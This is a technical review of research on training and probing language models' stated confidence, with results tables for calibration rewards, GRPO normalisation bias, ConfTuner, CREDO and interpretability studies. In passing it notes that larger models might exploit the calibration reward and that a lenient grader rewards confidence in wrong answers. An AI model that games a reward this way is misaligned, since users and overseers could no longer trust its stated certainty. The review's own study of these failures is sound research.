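Here the calibration reward improved both the model's overall level of confidence and how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The model's Brier score was 0.16, where lower is better, while always stating the average accuracy as its confidence would have given 0.24. If a confidence below 50% counts as a refusal, the model chose correctly between answering and refusing 78% of the time, compared with 39% for the model rewarded only for correctness.

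Correctness-only training slightly improved the discrimination of the stated confidence here, raising AUROC from 0.72 to 0.79, whereas on HotpotQA it seemed to destroy it. Part of the reason may be that this model had already been instruction-tuned, unlike the Qwen2.5-7B that Damani and colleagues used.

The critic's predictions were better calibrated than the model's own statements of confidence. The critic learns to predict the reward by minimising squared error, so when the reward is correctness, its prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right. PPO trains a critic anyway, so this estimate requires no extra training. However, it is a separate numerical output, and training the critic doesn't teach the model to state its confidence.

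Wu and colleagues point out that their small model separates its right and wrong answers better than GPT-5, a leading model of 2025. But they trained their model on thousands of mathematics problems with this reward and only prompted GPT-5. AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. A model's right and wrong answers are easier to separate when some problems are well within its reach and many are far beyond it than when the problems are near its limit. The same 100 problems will be a different mix of easy and hard for each model.

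They also trained the model to rate its confidence in each step of its solution, although the grader checked only the final answer. The reward uses one confidence per response, so they combined the step confidences by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. With multiplication, the model can overrate individual steps and still produce a reasonable overall confidence. Ten steps at 80% each give a product of 11%, which may be about right for a bad solution even though 80% is too high for the steps that contain the errors. Taking the lowest means the model must give at least one step a low rating for the overall confidence to be low.

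With GPT-5 judging each step, the AUROC for single steps was 0.62 before training, 0.74 after training with the product and 0.79 with the minimum. A single grade for the final answer was thus enough for the model to learn something about where its errors were. Its confidence figures were still far off, however, with a calibration error of 0.26 even with the minimum.

### A rerun and an extra confidence

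Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ran the method of Damani and colleagues again and proposed an addition. Their model also states a confidence r in its reasoning, next to the confidence q in its answer. The reward is then

if right: 1 − (1 − q)² − a × (q − r)²

if wrong: −q² − b × r²

where a and b are weights. The idea is that a model should be confident in an answer only if it also trusts the reasoning behind it. Lee and Lee trained three models on Big-Math with GRPO. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

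| Model | Reward | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 56.9 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Damani and colleagues | 54.8 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 66.6 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | Damani and colleagues | 66.0 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
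| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Correctness only | 59.5 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Damani and colleagues | 52.1 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | RL-ARC | 56.7 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

In the rerun, the Brier reward again greatly reduced overconfidence, but accuracy fell by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 points for the Llama model. This may be partly because the Brier term weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions.

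Lee and Lee also trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. With Damani and colleagues' reward, the model had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of only 0.57, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 in the original study. Its Brier score of 0.25 is what it would get by always stating its average accuracy. All of Lee and Lee's HotpotQA runs were less accurate than the original ones, so the set-ups must have differed, and researchers who propose a new method have little reason to tune the old one carefully. Still, the rerun reproduced the improvement in the level of confidence but little of the improvement in discrimination.

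RL-ARC beats the older reward on Brier score and ECE in all three models. However, when both weights are in use, it is no longer a proper scoring rule for the answer. If a and b both equal w and the answer has a chance p of being right, the model earns the most by stating

q = p / (1 + w × p × (1 − p))

When an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 58% confidence with w = 1 and 69% with w = 0.1. The reward is therefore biased towards understated confidence, which improves measured calibration as long as the models are overconfident. This could explain some of the drop in ECE. It can't explain why Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.83, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence reports, which this bias doesn't change.

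### How the training algorithm can defeat a sound reward

A model trained on a proper scoring rule can still become miscalibrated because of how the training algorithm processes the reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained language models to predict the probability of chance events, with a logarithmic score as the reward. Models trained with GRPO became highly overconfident, but models trained on the same reward with PPO or with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, were well calibrated.

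They trace the difference to one step in GRPO, which divides by the spread of the group's rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces a response. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the responses in a group say 70% while the other half say 80%. If the event happens, the Brier penalties are 0.09 and 0.04, so 80% does better by 0.05. If it doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.64, so 80% does worse by 0.15. On average, 80% loses:

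0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.15 = −0.01

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. Whatever the outcome, the better half of the group gets an advantage of +1 and the worse half gets −1. Now 80% wins on average:

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4

Training therefore raises the stated confidence. The same happens when the choice is between 80% and 90%, and so on up to 100%. For events with less than an even chance, training pushes the stated confidence towards zero. A scoring rule is proper because a confident error lowers the score more than a confident success raises it, and the division cancels this difference. The logarithmic score would give the same +1 and −1 in this example.

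The remedy is to leave out the division. Damani and colleagues did this, following an earlier forecasting study, so their results come from a modified GRPO.

The problem is most severe in forecasting, where every response in a group is scored against the same outcome. When a model answers an ordinary question 32 times, some answers may be right and others wrong, and the division then rescales all of them by the same factor. But if the model gives the same answer every time, the responses all share one outcome, as in forecasting. The flaw could therefore matter for factual questions too, because overconfidence does the most damage on questions that a model always gets wrong in the same way.

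Differences in training algorithm complicate comparisons between rewards. Wu and colleagues trained one version with a logarithmic reward using GRPO, which was more stable, and another with a Brier reward using PPO. On the 2024 AIME problems, the logarithmic version had a calibration error of 0.075 and the Brier version 0.032, but either the reward or the algorithm could be responsible for the difference.

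### Small models, short answers and automatic graders

Damani, Bani-Harouni, Wu and Lee trained models with between three and about nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect their method to work as well on larger models but lacked the computing power to check. Larger models might have better information about their own accuracy, but they might also be better at exploiting the reward.

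These researchers' reported margins of error mostly reflect the choice of test questions. They don't cover how much the result would change if someone repeated the same training. The gap between the two HotpotQA experiments suggests it could change quite a lot.

Nearly all the questions have a short answer that a program can check. But a legal opinion or a medical report contains many claims of varying certainty, and there is often no answer key. The step-by-step ratings of Wu and colleagues come closest to this situation, and the calibration of those ratings was the weakest part of the results.

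Even for short answers, the grader can be wrong. Bani-Harouni and colleagues count a trivia answer as right if its word overlap with the reference scores above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reference is "John Adams" and the model answers "John Quincy Adams", the score is 0.8, so the grader accepts the wrong president and the model gets a higher reward for being more confident in that answer.

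## Do direct supervision or a dedicated confidence output work better than reward?

A dedicated confidence output works better than reward in the most detailed comparison so far, though most of its advantage comes from how the researchers train it. Supervised training of written confidence has had mixed results, with one method bringing calibration error down about as far as the best reward experiments did and another leaving the model worse than before. All these methods, like the rewards, use information about whether answers were right, but they differ in how that information reaches the model.

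### Giving the model a number to copy

Supervised fine-tuning needs a confidence figure for each training answer, but nobody knows an answer's true chance of being right. In an early solution, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned a model to state its average accuracy on similar questions. If it got 40% of a certain kind of question right, it would learn to write "40%" after every question of that kind. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *ConfTuner* that this assumes the questions in a group are equivalent. A model could also match such targets just by recognising the kind of question.

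Another option is to fine-tune models directly on answers marked right or wrong, as Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) did in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. A thousand graded examples were enough to beat their baselines, whereas Damani and colleagues' main reward run used 640,000 graded answers, though that run also had to teach the model to answer. Good results required changing the model's own features, which Kapoor and colleagues did with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. Many models could also estimate the uncertainty of other models, so self-knowledge can't fully explain the results.

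A model's success rate on each question is a more precise confidence target than a group average and less noisy than a single outcome. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, by the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli, tests this target on Gemma 3 4B, a small instruction-tuned model that initially stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of its answers. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The target was 5% if none of the ten answers was right and 95% if all ten were.

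Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. But this filter removed nearly all the low targets. Of the 1,107 questions that remained, 963 had a target of 95%, so the model could do well by always writing "95%". AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, which met the preregistered criterion for stopping.

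In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli put the other 893 questions back and trained again, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same confidence figures, shuffled at random among the questions, stayed at 0.501. The model therefore has to be trained with each figure matched to the right question, and learning the format alone doesn't help.

Even the rescued model was not calibrated. It wrote 5% or 95% after almost every answer, but it was right 22% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77% of the time when it wrote 95%. Its use of 5% and 95% largely reflects the training data, because the model had got 85% of the questions either all right or all wrong. Accuracy again fell by about 7.5 percentage points. It fell just as much with the filter, so the wrong answers in the training data were probably not the cause.

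Cacioli compares the result with the ten-sample score's AUROC of 0.999, but that score counts right answers, so computing it requires the answer key. A fairer comparison is with a probe on the untrained model's activations, which reached 0.837 at its best position. The written confidence was better than before but still worse than this probe.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning stage that trains the confidence figure on every response but trains the reasoning and answer only on correct ones. The model can then learn to write a low figure after a wrong answer without learning to produce the wrong answer. This stage comes before reinforcement learning and spreads the confidence targets over the whole range. This addresses a weakness of reward, which can only reinforce figures that the model already writes.

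### A loss for every number the model could write

Another problem with ordinary fine-tuning is that it treats "5%" and "95%" as unrelated pieces of text. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of answer right 30% of the time, and the training target is "95%" after a right answer and "5%" after a wrong one. The model learns to give "95%" a probability of 30% and "5%" a probability of 70%. If it then writes the more likely figure, it always writes "5%", even though the calibrated figure is 30%.

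ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, replaces the usual loss on the confidence token with

loss = Σ qᵢ × (correct − i/100)²

where qᵢ is the probability that the model writes i%. This is the average Brier penalty that the model would get if it wrote its confidence many times. In the example, always writing "5%" costs 0.27 on average and always writing "30%" costs 0.21. Li and colleagues prove that the lowest expected loss comes from putting all the probability on the figure closest to the true chance of being right.

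ConfTuner has the same aim as a Brier reward, but it doesn't have to sample confidence figures. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "90%" and "60%", and its answer is wrong. The penalties are 0.81 and 0.36, and the loss includes both, so one training step makes "90%" less likely and "60%" more likely. Reinforcement learning needs sampled responses with different figures to learn the same thing.

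The push on each figure is still proportional to its current probability:

gradient for figure i = qᵢ × (penaltyᵢ − average penalty)

If the model gives "30%" a probability of 0.001, the gradient toward that figure is only about 0.0005, even though "30%" would be a far better answer than "90%". ConfTuner makes it easier for the model to discover unused figures but doesn't remove the difficulty.

Li and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on HotpotQA. They compared ConfTuner with SaySelf, which builds its targets from agreement between responses, and LACIE, which relies on a model's judgement. The table gives ECE on HotpotQA.

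| Model | Before training | SaySelf | LACIE | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The Llama result is close to the 0.03 that Damani and colleagues got with a reward. The Qwen result is still very poor, even though they used the pretrained version of the same model. The difference might arise because an instruction-tuned model responds slowly to ConfTuner's loss if it puts nearly all its probability on a few high figures. The two groups also used different versions of HotpotQA and different prompts.

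### Reading the confidence instead of sampling it

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, argue that the trouble with reward lies in having the model write a number at all. When a model samples its confidence as text, its average squared penalty is

average penalty = (average confidence − target)² + variance of the confidence

Under the Brier reward, a model that writes "60%" half the time and "80%" half the time after the same answer scores 0.01 lower on average than one that always writes "70%". It can avoid this loss by always writing the same figure after the same text, and it can still use different figures after different texts. In practice, models tend to reuse a few figures. The model trained with the Brier reward used 15 distinct values across all the mathematics answers, so right and wrong answers often share the same figure. The untrained model also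 reused a few figures, so reward didn't create the problem.

Sampling also limits what the model can learn from each answer. Fan and colleagues compare two gradients:

sampled number: (penalty − baseline) × ∇ log P(number)

direct readout: (∂penalty/∂c) × ∇c

Here ∇ is the direction of change in the parameters that increases a quantity fastest, and the baseline is a reference value, such as the group average. When the model samples its confidence as a written number, the penalty only determines how much more or less likely that number should become, not whether a higher or lower number would have been better. When the model computes a confidence c without sampling, the derivative of the penalty gives both the direction and the size of the correction.

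This argument applies when a model samples a number and a reward scores it. ConfTuner also uses written numbers, but it gets an exact gradient because each possible number is a single token and the loss covers all of them. Fan and colleagues don't include ConfTuner in their comparison.

Their own method, CREDO, works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution, then an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and then one of two reserved tokens, which stand for "high" and "low".
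2. The confidence is the probability of "high" divided by the combined probability of the two tokens. It can take any value between 0 and 1, whichever token the model writes.
3. The model answers each question eight times. The target for each answer is halfway between its own outcome (1 or 0) and the share of the eight that were right. If two of the eight were right, the target is 0.625 for a right answer and 0.125 for a wrong one.
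4. Training reduces the squared distance between confidence and target by ordinary gradient descent. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning rewards the solution for being right and the analysis for leading to a confidence near the target.
5. Answers whose outcome was far from the stated confidence get extra weight when training updates the solution. A confident mistake thus counts for more than an expected one.

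For this readout, the direct gradient becomes

2(c − t) × c(1 − c) × ∇(score of "high" − score of "low")

where t is the target. If c is 0.9 and t is 0.3, the first two factors multiply to 0.11, and training lowers the score of "high" relative to "low". The factor c(1 − c) shrinks near the extremes, so a confidence of 99% gets a smaller correction than one of 90% even when the answer is wrong. The log loss used in pretraining has no such factor.

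Averaging in the whole group makes the target less noisy but also biases the confidence towards the model's average success on the question. If one solution has a 90% chance of being right on a question the model gets right half the time, CREDO's best readout is 73%. Fan and colleagues derive this bias and treat the target as a compromise between noise and accuracy.

### A rival that also separates the two tasks

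CREDO takes its mixed target from DCPO, the method in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) by Ma, Wen and colleagues. They argue that accuracy and calibration pull a model's parameters in conflicting directions, and they report that separating the two improves calibration while preserving reasoning. In DCPO, the reasoning tokens get a reward for correctness only. The confidence tokens get

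reward = −|confidence − target|

where the target again mixes the outcome with the group's success rate, as Fan and colleagues give the formula.

The plain distance causes a problem if the outcome has much weight. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time, and the target is an equal mix of the group's success rate and the outcome. In a large group, the target is about 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it does best by writing 85%, the more common target. With a squared distance, as in CREDO, it does best by writing the average target, which is 70%. Fan and colleagues report that Ma and colleagues' analysis finds the optimal figure calibrated, which would be true if the target were the group's success rate alone.

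Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each method, using three random seeds per method. They tested on seven sets of mathematics problems and four of programming problems, and averaged the results over the sets.

| Method | Maths: accuracy (%) | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Code: accuracy (%) | Code: ECE | Code: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.9 | 0.472 | 0.644 | 45.5 | 0.418 | 0.690 |
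| Correctness only | 70.6 | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1 | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| Brier reward | 68.2 | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3 | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| DCPO | 72.2 | 0.217 | 0.848 | 57.6 | 0.153 | 0.776 |
| CREDO | 75.2 | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0 | 0.064 | 0.850 |

CREDO has the best average in every column, although its lead over the Brier reward in ECE on code is within the variation between seeds. DCPO preserved accuracy in mathematics and separated right answers from wrong ones better than the Brier reward. But its ECE was no lower than with correctness-only training, which is consistent with the problem with plain distance.

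The averages give a lot of weight to hard competition problems. Three of the seven mathematics sets have only 30 problems each, and calibration errors were much larger on them. On MATH-500, an easier set, the correctness-only model got 94% right and had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.051 for CREDO.

The baselines may also have been at a disadvantage. Fan and colleagues' formula for GRPO includes division by the group's standard deviation, which Damani and colleagues removed because it can cause overconfidence. If the Brier reward run kept the division, the table understates how well that reward can work.

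### Which part of CREDO does the work?

Fan and colleagues recovered much of the lost discrimination without retraining the models. They averaged over the digits a model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the number it wrote. This raised the AUROC of the correctness-only model in mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864, slightly above the Brier reward model read in the same way (0.852). Sampling a single number had therefore lost some of the correctness-only model's information about which answers were correct. But its ECE barely changed (0.199 to 0.192), so its level of confidence still needed training.

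Further experiments changed one part of the method at a time. All the results below come from one seed.

| Version | Maths: accuracy (%) | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Code: accuracy (%) | Code: ECE | Code: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CREDO | 75.3 | 0.094 | 0.933 | 61.4 | 0.052 | 0.869 |
| No direct loss on the confidence | 69.6 | 0.241 | 0.880 | 61.1 | 0.172 | 0.857 |
| Two tokens, trained only by reward | 69.5 | 0.262 | 0.869 | 58.8 | 0.187 | 0.818 |
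| Average over digits, trained directly | 67.6 | 0.251 | 0.671 | 58.7 | 0.180 | 0.724 |
| No written analysis | 70.9 | 0.096 | 0.902 | 58.7 | 0.048 | 0.868 |
| No extra weight for surprises | 72.1 | 0.122 | 0.904 | 57.2 | 0.051 | 0.843 |
| Correctness only, with a separate output | 70.2 | 0.106 | 0.902 | 59.9 | 0.125 | 0.832 |

The two reserved tokens don't produce calibration by themselves. Training them with reward alone gave an ECE no better than the correctness-only model's in the main comparison. Without the direct loss, AUROC stayed fairly high but ECE more than doubled in mathematics and more than tripled in code, so the direct loss mainly corrects the level of confidence.

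In the last row, which may matter most, Fan and colleagues added a separate output to a correctness-only model and trained it to predict whether each answer was right. This simple addition came close to CREDO's calibration in mathematics, but CREDO was clearly better in code. Wu and colleagues' critic, which also predicts correctness directly, was better calibrated than the model's written confidence. In Damani and colleagues' experiments on HotpotQA, a separate classifier came close to the Brier reward.

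The average over digits did badly even with a direct loss, although ConfTuner succeeded with written numbers. The two methods use different losses. ConfTuner averages the penalties for all possible figures, so spreading probability over several figures increases the penalty. The version in the table averages the figures first and then computes one penalty, so an even mix of 0% and 100% gets the same penalty as a firm 50%. ConfTuner also trains a single confidence token, while the digit version combines two positions in the text.

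Changing the weight of CREDO's direct loss affects its accuracy gain more than its calibration. Fan and colleagues tried four weights in mathematics, and ECE stayed between 0.089 and 0.123. Accuracy was 75.3% at the weight they chose but between 70.8% and 71.6% at the other three, about the same as with correctness-only training on that seed (71.7%). The gain held up over three seeds at the chosen weight, but it may depend on finding the right weight.

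Finely graded confidence makes it easier to decide which answers to withhold. In mathematics, CREDO produced 372 distinct confidence values, compared with 15 for the Brier reward. When each model answered only the 80% of problems it was most confident about, CREDO was right 96% of the time and the model trained with the Brier reward was right 91% of the time. However, CREDO writes only a "high" or "low" token in its text, so getting the percentage requires software that reads its token probabilities, whereas anyone can read a written number.

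### A comparison in which reward wins

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about supervision. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same reward that Damani and colleagues used and compared this approach with simpler methods on 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, which require combining facts from several articles.

| Method | Exactly right (%) | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% (%) |
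|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5 | 0.357 | 88.5 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 24.4 | 0.340 | 39.7 |
| One temperature for all answers | 24.5 | 0.185 | 69.4 |
| A temperature for each answer | 24.5 | 0.166 | 53.4 |
| Fine-tuning on word-overlap scores | 21.1 | 0.226 | 7.3 |
| Fine-tuning on four confidence levels | 22.4 | 0.204 | 8.6 |
| Calibration reward | 27.4 | 0.036 | 3.2 |

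Reward has the lowest calibration error and the highest accuracy, but the temperature methods were unlikely to do well on these questions. Like the correction that Kadavath and colleagues used, they divide the log-odds of the confidence by a number. This can move a confidence towards 50% or away from it, but never across it, so no temperature can turn 90% into 25%. The model was right only a quarter of the time, so the correction had to be able to lower confidences to well below 50%. A simple table that replaces each stated confidence with the model's success rate at that confidence on the training questions could do this, but Guo and colleagues don't test one.

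Guo and colleagues trained the supervised versions to reproduce the untrained model's reasoning and answers, including the wrong ones, and changed only the confidence figure. The reward, by contrast, also favoured right answers, so the gap in accuracy doesn't show that supervising confidence is harmful in itself. In the first supervised version, the confidence target was the word overlap between the answer and the reference, limited to between 5% and 95%. Most answers were wrong, so many targets must have been low, and a model that copies the most common target would write low figures too often. That would explain why these models were rarely overconfident but still poorly calibrated.

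The result for reward is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues report an ECE of 0.036 in this comparison, but 0.133 for the same reward and number format in a test of reward designs, with the same accuracy of 27.4%. Their breakdown by dataset lists 0.164 for 2WikiMultihopQA, almost the same as the 0.166 for a temperature per answer. The untrained model's ECE also varies (0.357, 0.647 and 0.407), so the evaluations apparently differed. If the higher figures are closer to the truth, reward yields an ECE little or no better than that of the better temperature method.

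Calibration also depended on how the model wrote its confidence. With the same reward, ECE was 0.133 for decimals such as "0.7" and 0.234 for an integer-style format. The reward-trained Llama model used only seven different confidence values, the same kind of collapse that Fan and colleagues found.

Both studies could be right, because they tested different kinds of supervision. Guo and colleagues train the model to copy a confidence figure as text, along with an answer that may be wrong. Fan and colleagues apply a direct loss to a numerical output and use reinforcement learning to improve the answers. The evidence favours a direct loss over a reward for setting the level of confidence, but it doesn't favour training the model to copy figures.

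A model may not need training on confidence if the only goal is to decide which questions to answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA answers alone and uses agreement between eight samples as its confidence. The paper measures the average error rate as the model goes from answering only its most confident questions to answering all of them. The fine-tuned model scored 0.51, the same as one trained with the Brier reward, while correctness-only training scored 0.56. A reward designed for choosing which questions to answer did better, at 0.44, and needed only one response per question. The average error rate depends on accuracy and discrimination, but not on whether the confidence figures are calibrated.

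### How much of this is a change in architecture?

Most of these methods hardly change the network. ConfTuner changes only the loss. CREDO adds two entries to the model's vocabulary and reads their probabilities in a new way. The correctness-only model has a small separate output but otherwise works as before. When one of these methods beats reward, the more likely reason is that a direct loss makes better use of the same right-or-wrong outcomes, not that language models lack some component they need for calibration.

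*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes no text. It reads a document and a question with a fixed set of answers, such as which department should handle a court letter, and returns a probability for each answer. The model encodes each answer separately, so their order can't affect the probabilities. Small output layers then compare the answers and compute the probabilities. Antunes and colleagues train the model on known answers with proper scoring rules. They say this leads to the same optimum as a calibration reward, without the noise of sampling.

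This is possible because the answer options are known in advance. The network can give each option a probability in one pass, as an ordinary classifier does, without having to judge an answer it has just written. That makes calibration much easier to train, but it doesn't help with open-ended questions or long reasoning. The evidence is also preliminary. A first version agreed with an existing language model classifier on 91% of new legal documents, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy or calibration. Antunes and colleagues leave the full evaluation on real data to a companion paper.

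## What inside a model produces the confidence it states?

In the models researchers have examined so far, the confidence a model states depends largely on a signal that forms right after it answers, before anyone asks for a rating. Researchers disagree about how closely that signal tracks whether the answer is right. None of the models discussed here had received the calibration training described so far.

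A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer passes its activations, the numbers that a probe reads, to the next. At each token, the model can also use the activations of earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention, but not those of later ones. Its computation at any point therefore depends only on the text up to that point, which lets researchers work out when a computation happens.

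### A rating that forms before the request

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model from Google DeepMind, where they all work. They showed the model a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier, then asked it to rate its confidence, without reasoning first, by choosing one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

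The model might compute its confidence only when it reaches the request for it, or it might compute it right after reading the answer and store the result. Researchers can test for a stored result at the line break straight after the answer, because the request comes later in the text.

Probes could predict the rating from the activations at the line break and from those at the next token. Probes alone couldn't show which activations the rating depends on, so Kumaran and colleagues also changed activations to see whether the rating changed. Changing the activations at the next token had no effect on the rating.

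In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations. To find it, Kumaran and colleagues took 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance", all of them correct, and computed

direction = average activations (high rating) − average activations (low rating)

Adding this direction at the line break raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 of 62. If the model computed its confidence only when asked for a rating, steering at the line break should have had no effect. Steering also worked at the final colon, where the model is about to write its rating, but only at later layers (30 to 35). Steering at the colon before the answer, whose activations produce the answer's first token, had no effect. That counts against the idea that the rating just reuses the signal that determined the answer.

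Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Kumaran and colleagues first replaced the answer's tokens with averages, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single token and a single layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token brought back none. In the reverse experiment, they left the answer alone and replaced only the line break's activations with an average. This disrupted only some of the ratings, so the line break contributes to the model's stated confidence, but the model can also produce a rating without it.

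Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break holds confidence in the answer or only a summary of it by swapping the line break's activations between questions. Ratings fell when a question with a high rating received activations from one with a low rating, and rose when the swap was reversed. Swaps between questions with similar ratings controlled for the disruption that activations from any other question would cause. Since the visible question and answer never changed, the line break must carry information about confidence that applies across questions.

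Finally, they blocked attention between particular tokens to see which path the information takes. The table shows how often this changed the rating.

| Attention blocked | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| From the final colon to the question and answer | about 10% |
| From the final colon to the token after the line break (control) | about 10% |
| From all later tokens to the line break | 20% |
| From all later tokens to the last token of the answer | 50% |
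| The same, except that the line break can still read it | 20% |
| From all later tokens to the whole answer | 70% |
| The same, except that the line break can still read it | 40% |

Blocking the final colon from attending to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, so the model doesn't assess the answer directly when it writes the rating. Letting the line break attend to the answer reduced the share of ratings that changed by 30 percentage points in both cases. But 40% of ratings still changed when only the line break could attend to the whole answer, so some of the information reaches the rating by another route. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe storage and later retrieval as the main route but not the only one.

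They also make the stronger claim that the model computes its confidence automatically whenever it answers. This is less certain, because the model was rereading its answer rather than writing it. They argue that its activations would be the same either way, since these depend only on the preceding text. But the model first wrote its answers under a prompt that began with instructions about confidence, so the preceding text was different. The later prompt also opens by introducing an answer as one the model gave before, which might hint that an evaluation is coming.

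The pattern at the line break held for percentage ratings, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. It held only partly in Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering. Patching and swapping also worked in Magistral Small, but replacing the line break's activations with an average had no effect. Probes found the same information spread through the written reasoning, especially near its end, so the model could probably retrieve it from there.

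### What token probabilities leave unexplained

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model simply converts its token probabilities into words when it states its confidence. Six summaries of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, including their mean, minimum and variance, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained another 38 percentage points. That may be an underestimate, because a probe with a different setting explained about 75% from the activations alone.

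Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker link in a broader survey, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They compared the two kinds of confidence in 30 models on eight sets of questions with fixed answer options. The average correlation across questions was 0.135, so one measure accounts for roughly 2% of the variance in the other.

Some of this weakness comes from the ratings models choose. If a model writes 9 or 10 out of 10 after nearly every answer, its ratings can't correlate strongly with anything. Zhang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models often bunch both their ratings and their token probabilities near the top of the scale. Their stated confidence was also worse calibrated than that of pretrained models (an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191), although their ratings and token probabilities were no less correlated. Adding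 criticism or approval to the prompt could raise the ratings without bringing them closer to the token probabilities.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the variance in stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But a signal can explain much of the variation in a model's confidence ratings without indicating whether its answers are right. In their data, the average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71). When the model rated the same answers under two different prompts, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.63, so one set explains about 40% of the variance in the other. Much of what token probabilities miss could therefore come from the wording of the prompt.

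The steering experiment doesn't settle this either. Kumaran and colleagues sensibly used only correct answers to find the direction, so it can't simply be a direction for being right. But this leaves open how strongly the direction is related to accuracy.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar looked separately for internal signals of a model's accuracy and of its stated confidence. One prompt asked the model to solve a problem and didn't mention confidence. Another asked it to rate its chance of solving the problem, without making an attempt. They then trained one probe to predict how often the model solved each problem in 50 attempts, and a second to predict the confidence it stated. Most of their detailed results come from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B.

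On new questions, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variance in accuracy, and the confidence probe explained 85% of the variance in stated confidence. A linear probe gives each activation a weight, and the weights form a direction. The cosine similarity of two probes' directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For accuracy and stated confidence, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

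Two signals can be correlated even when their directions in the model are at right angles. On a road that runs north-east, for example, anyone who has gone further north has also gone further east. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and retested the confidence probe, which kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. When they instead removed the ten directions that best predicted confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. The strongest correlation they could find between the two sets of directions was 0.40, so some connection remains, but stated confidence seems to use very little of the information the accuracy probe finds.

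Miao and Ungar could control the confidence a model states by steering its activations along a particular direction. They found this direction by comparing activations for the same question under instructions to be more or less confident. Because the question's difficulty stays constant, the direction reflects how confidently the model speaks, regardless of its chance of being right. Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of 45% on mathematics problems, and steering moved this to 18% or 86%. A direction found on mathematics also worked on trivia, and directions from pretrained models worked in their instruction-tuned versions.

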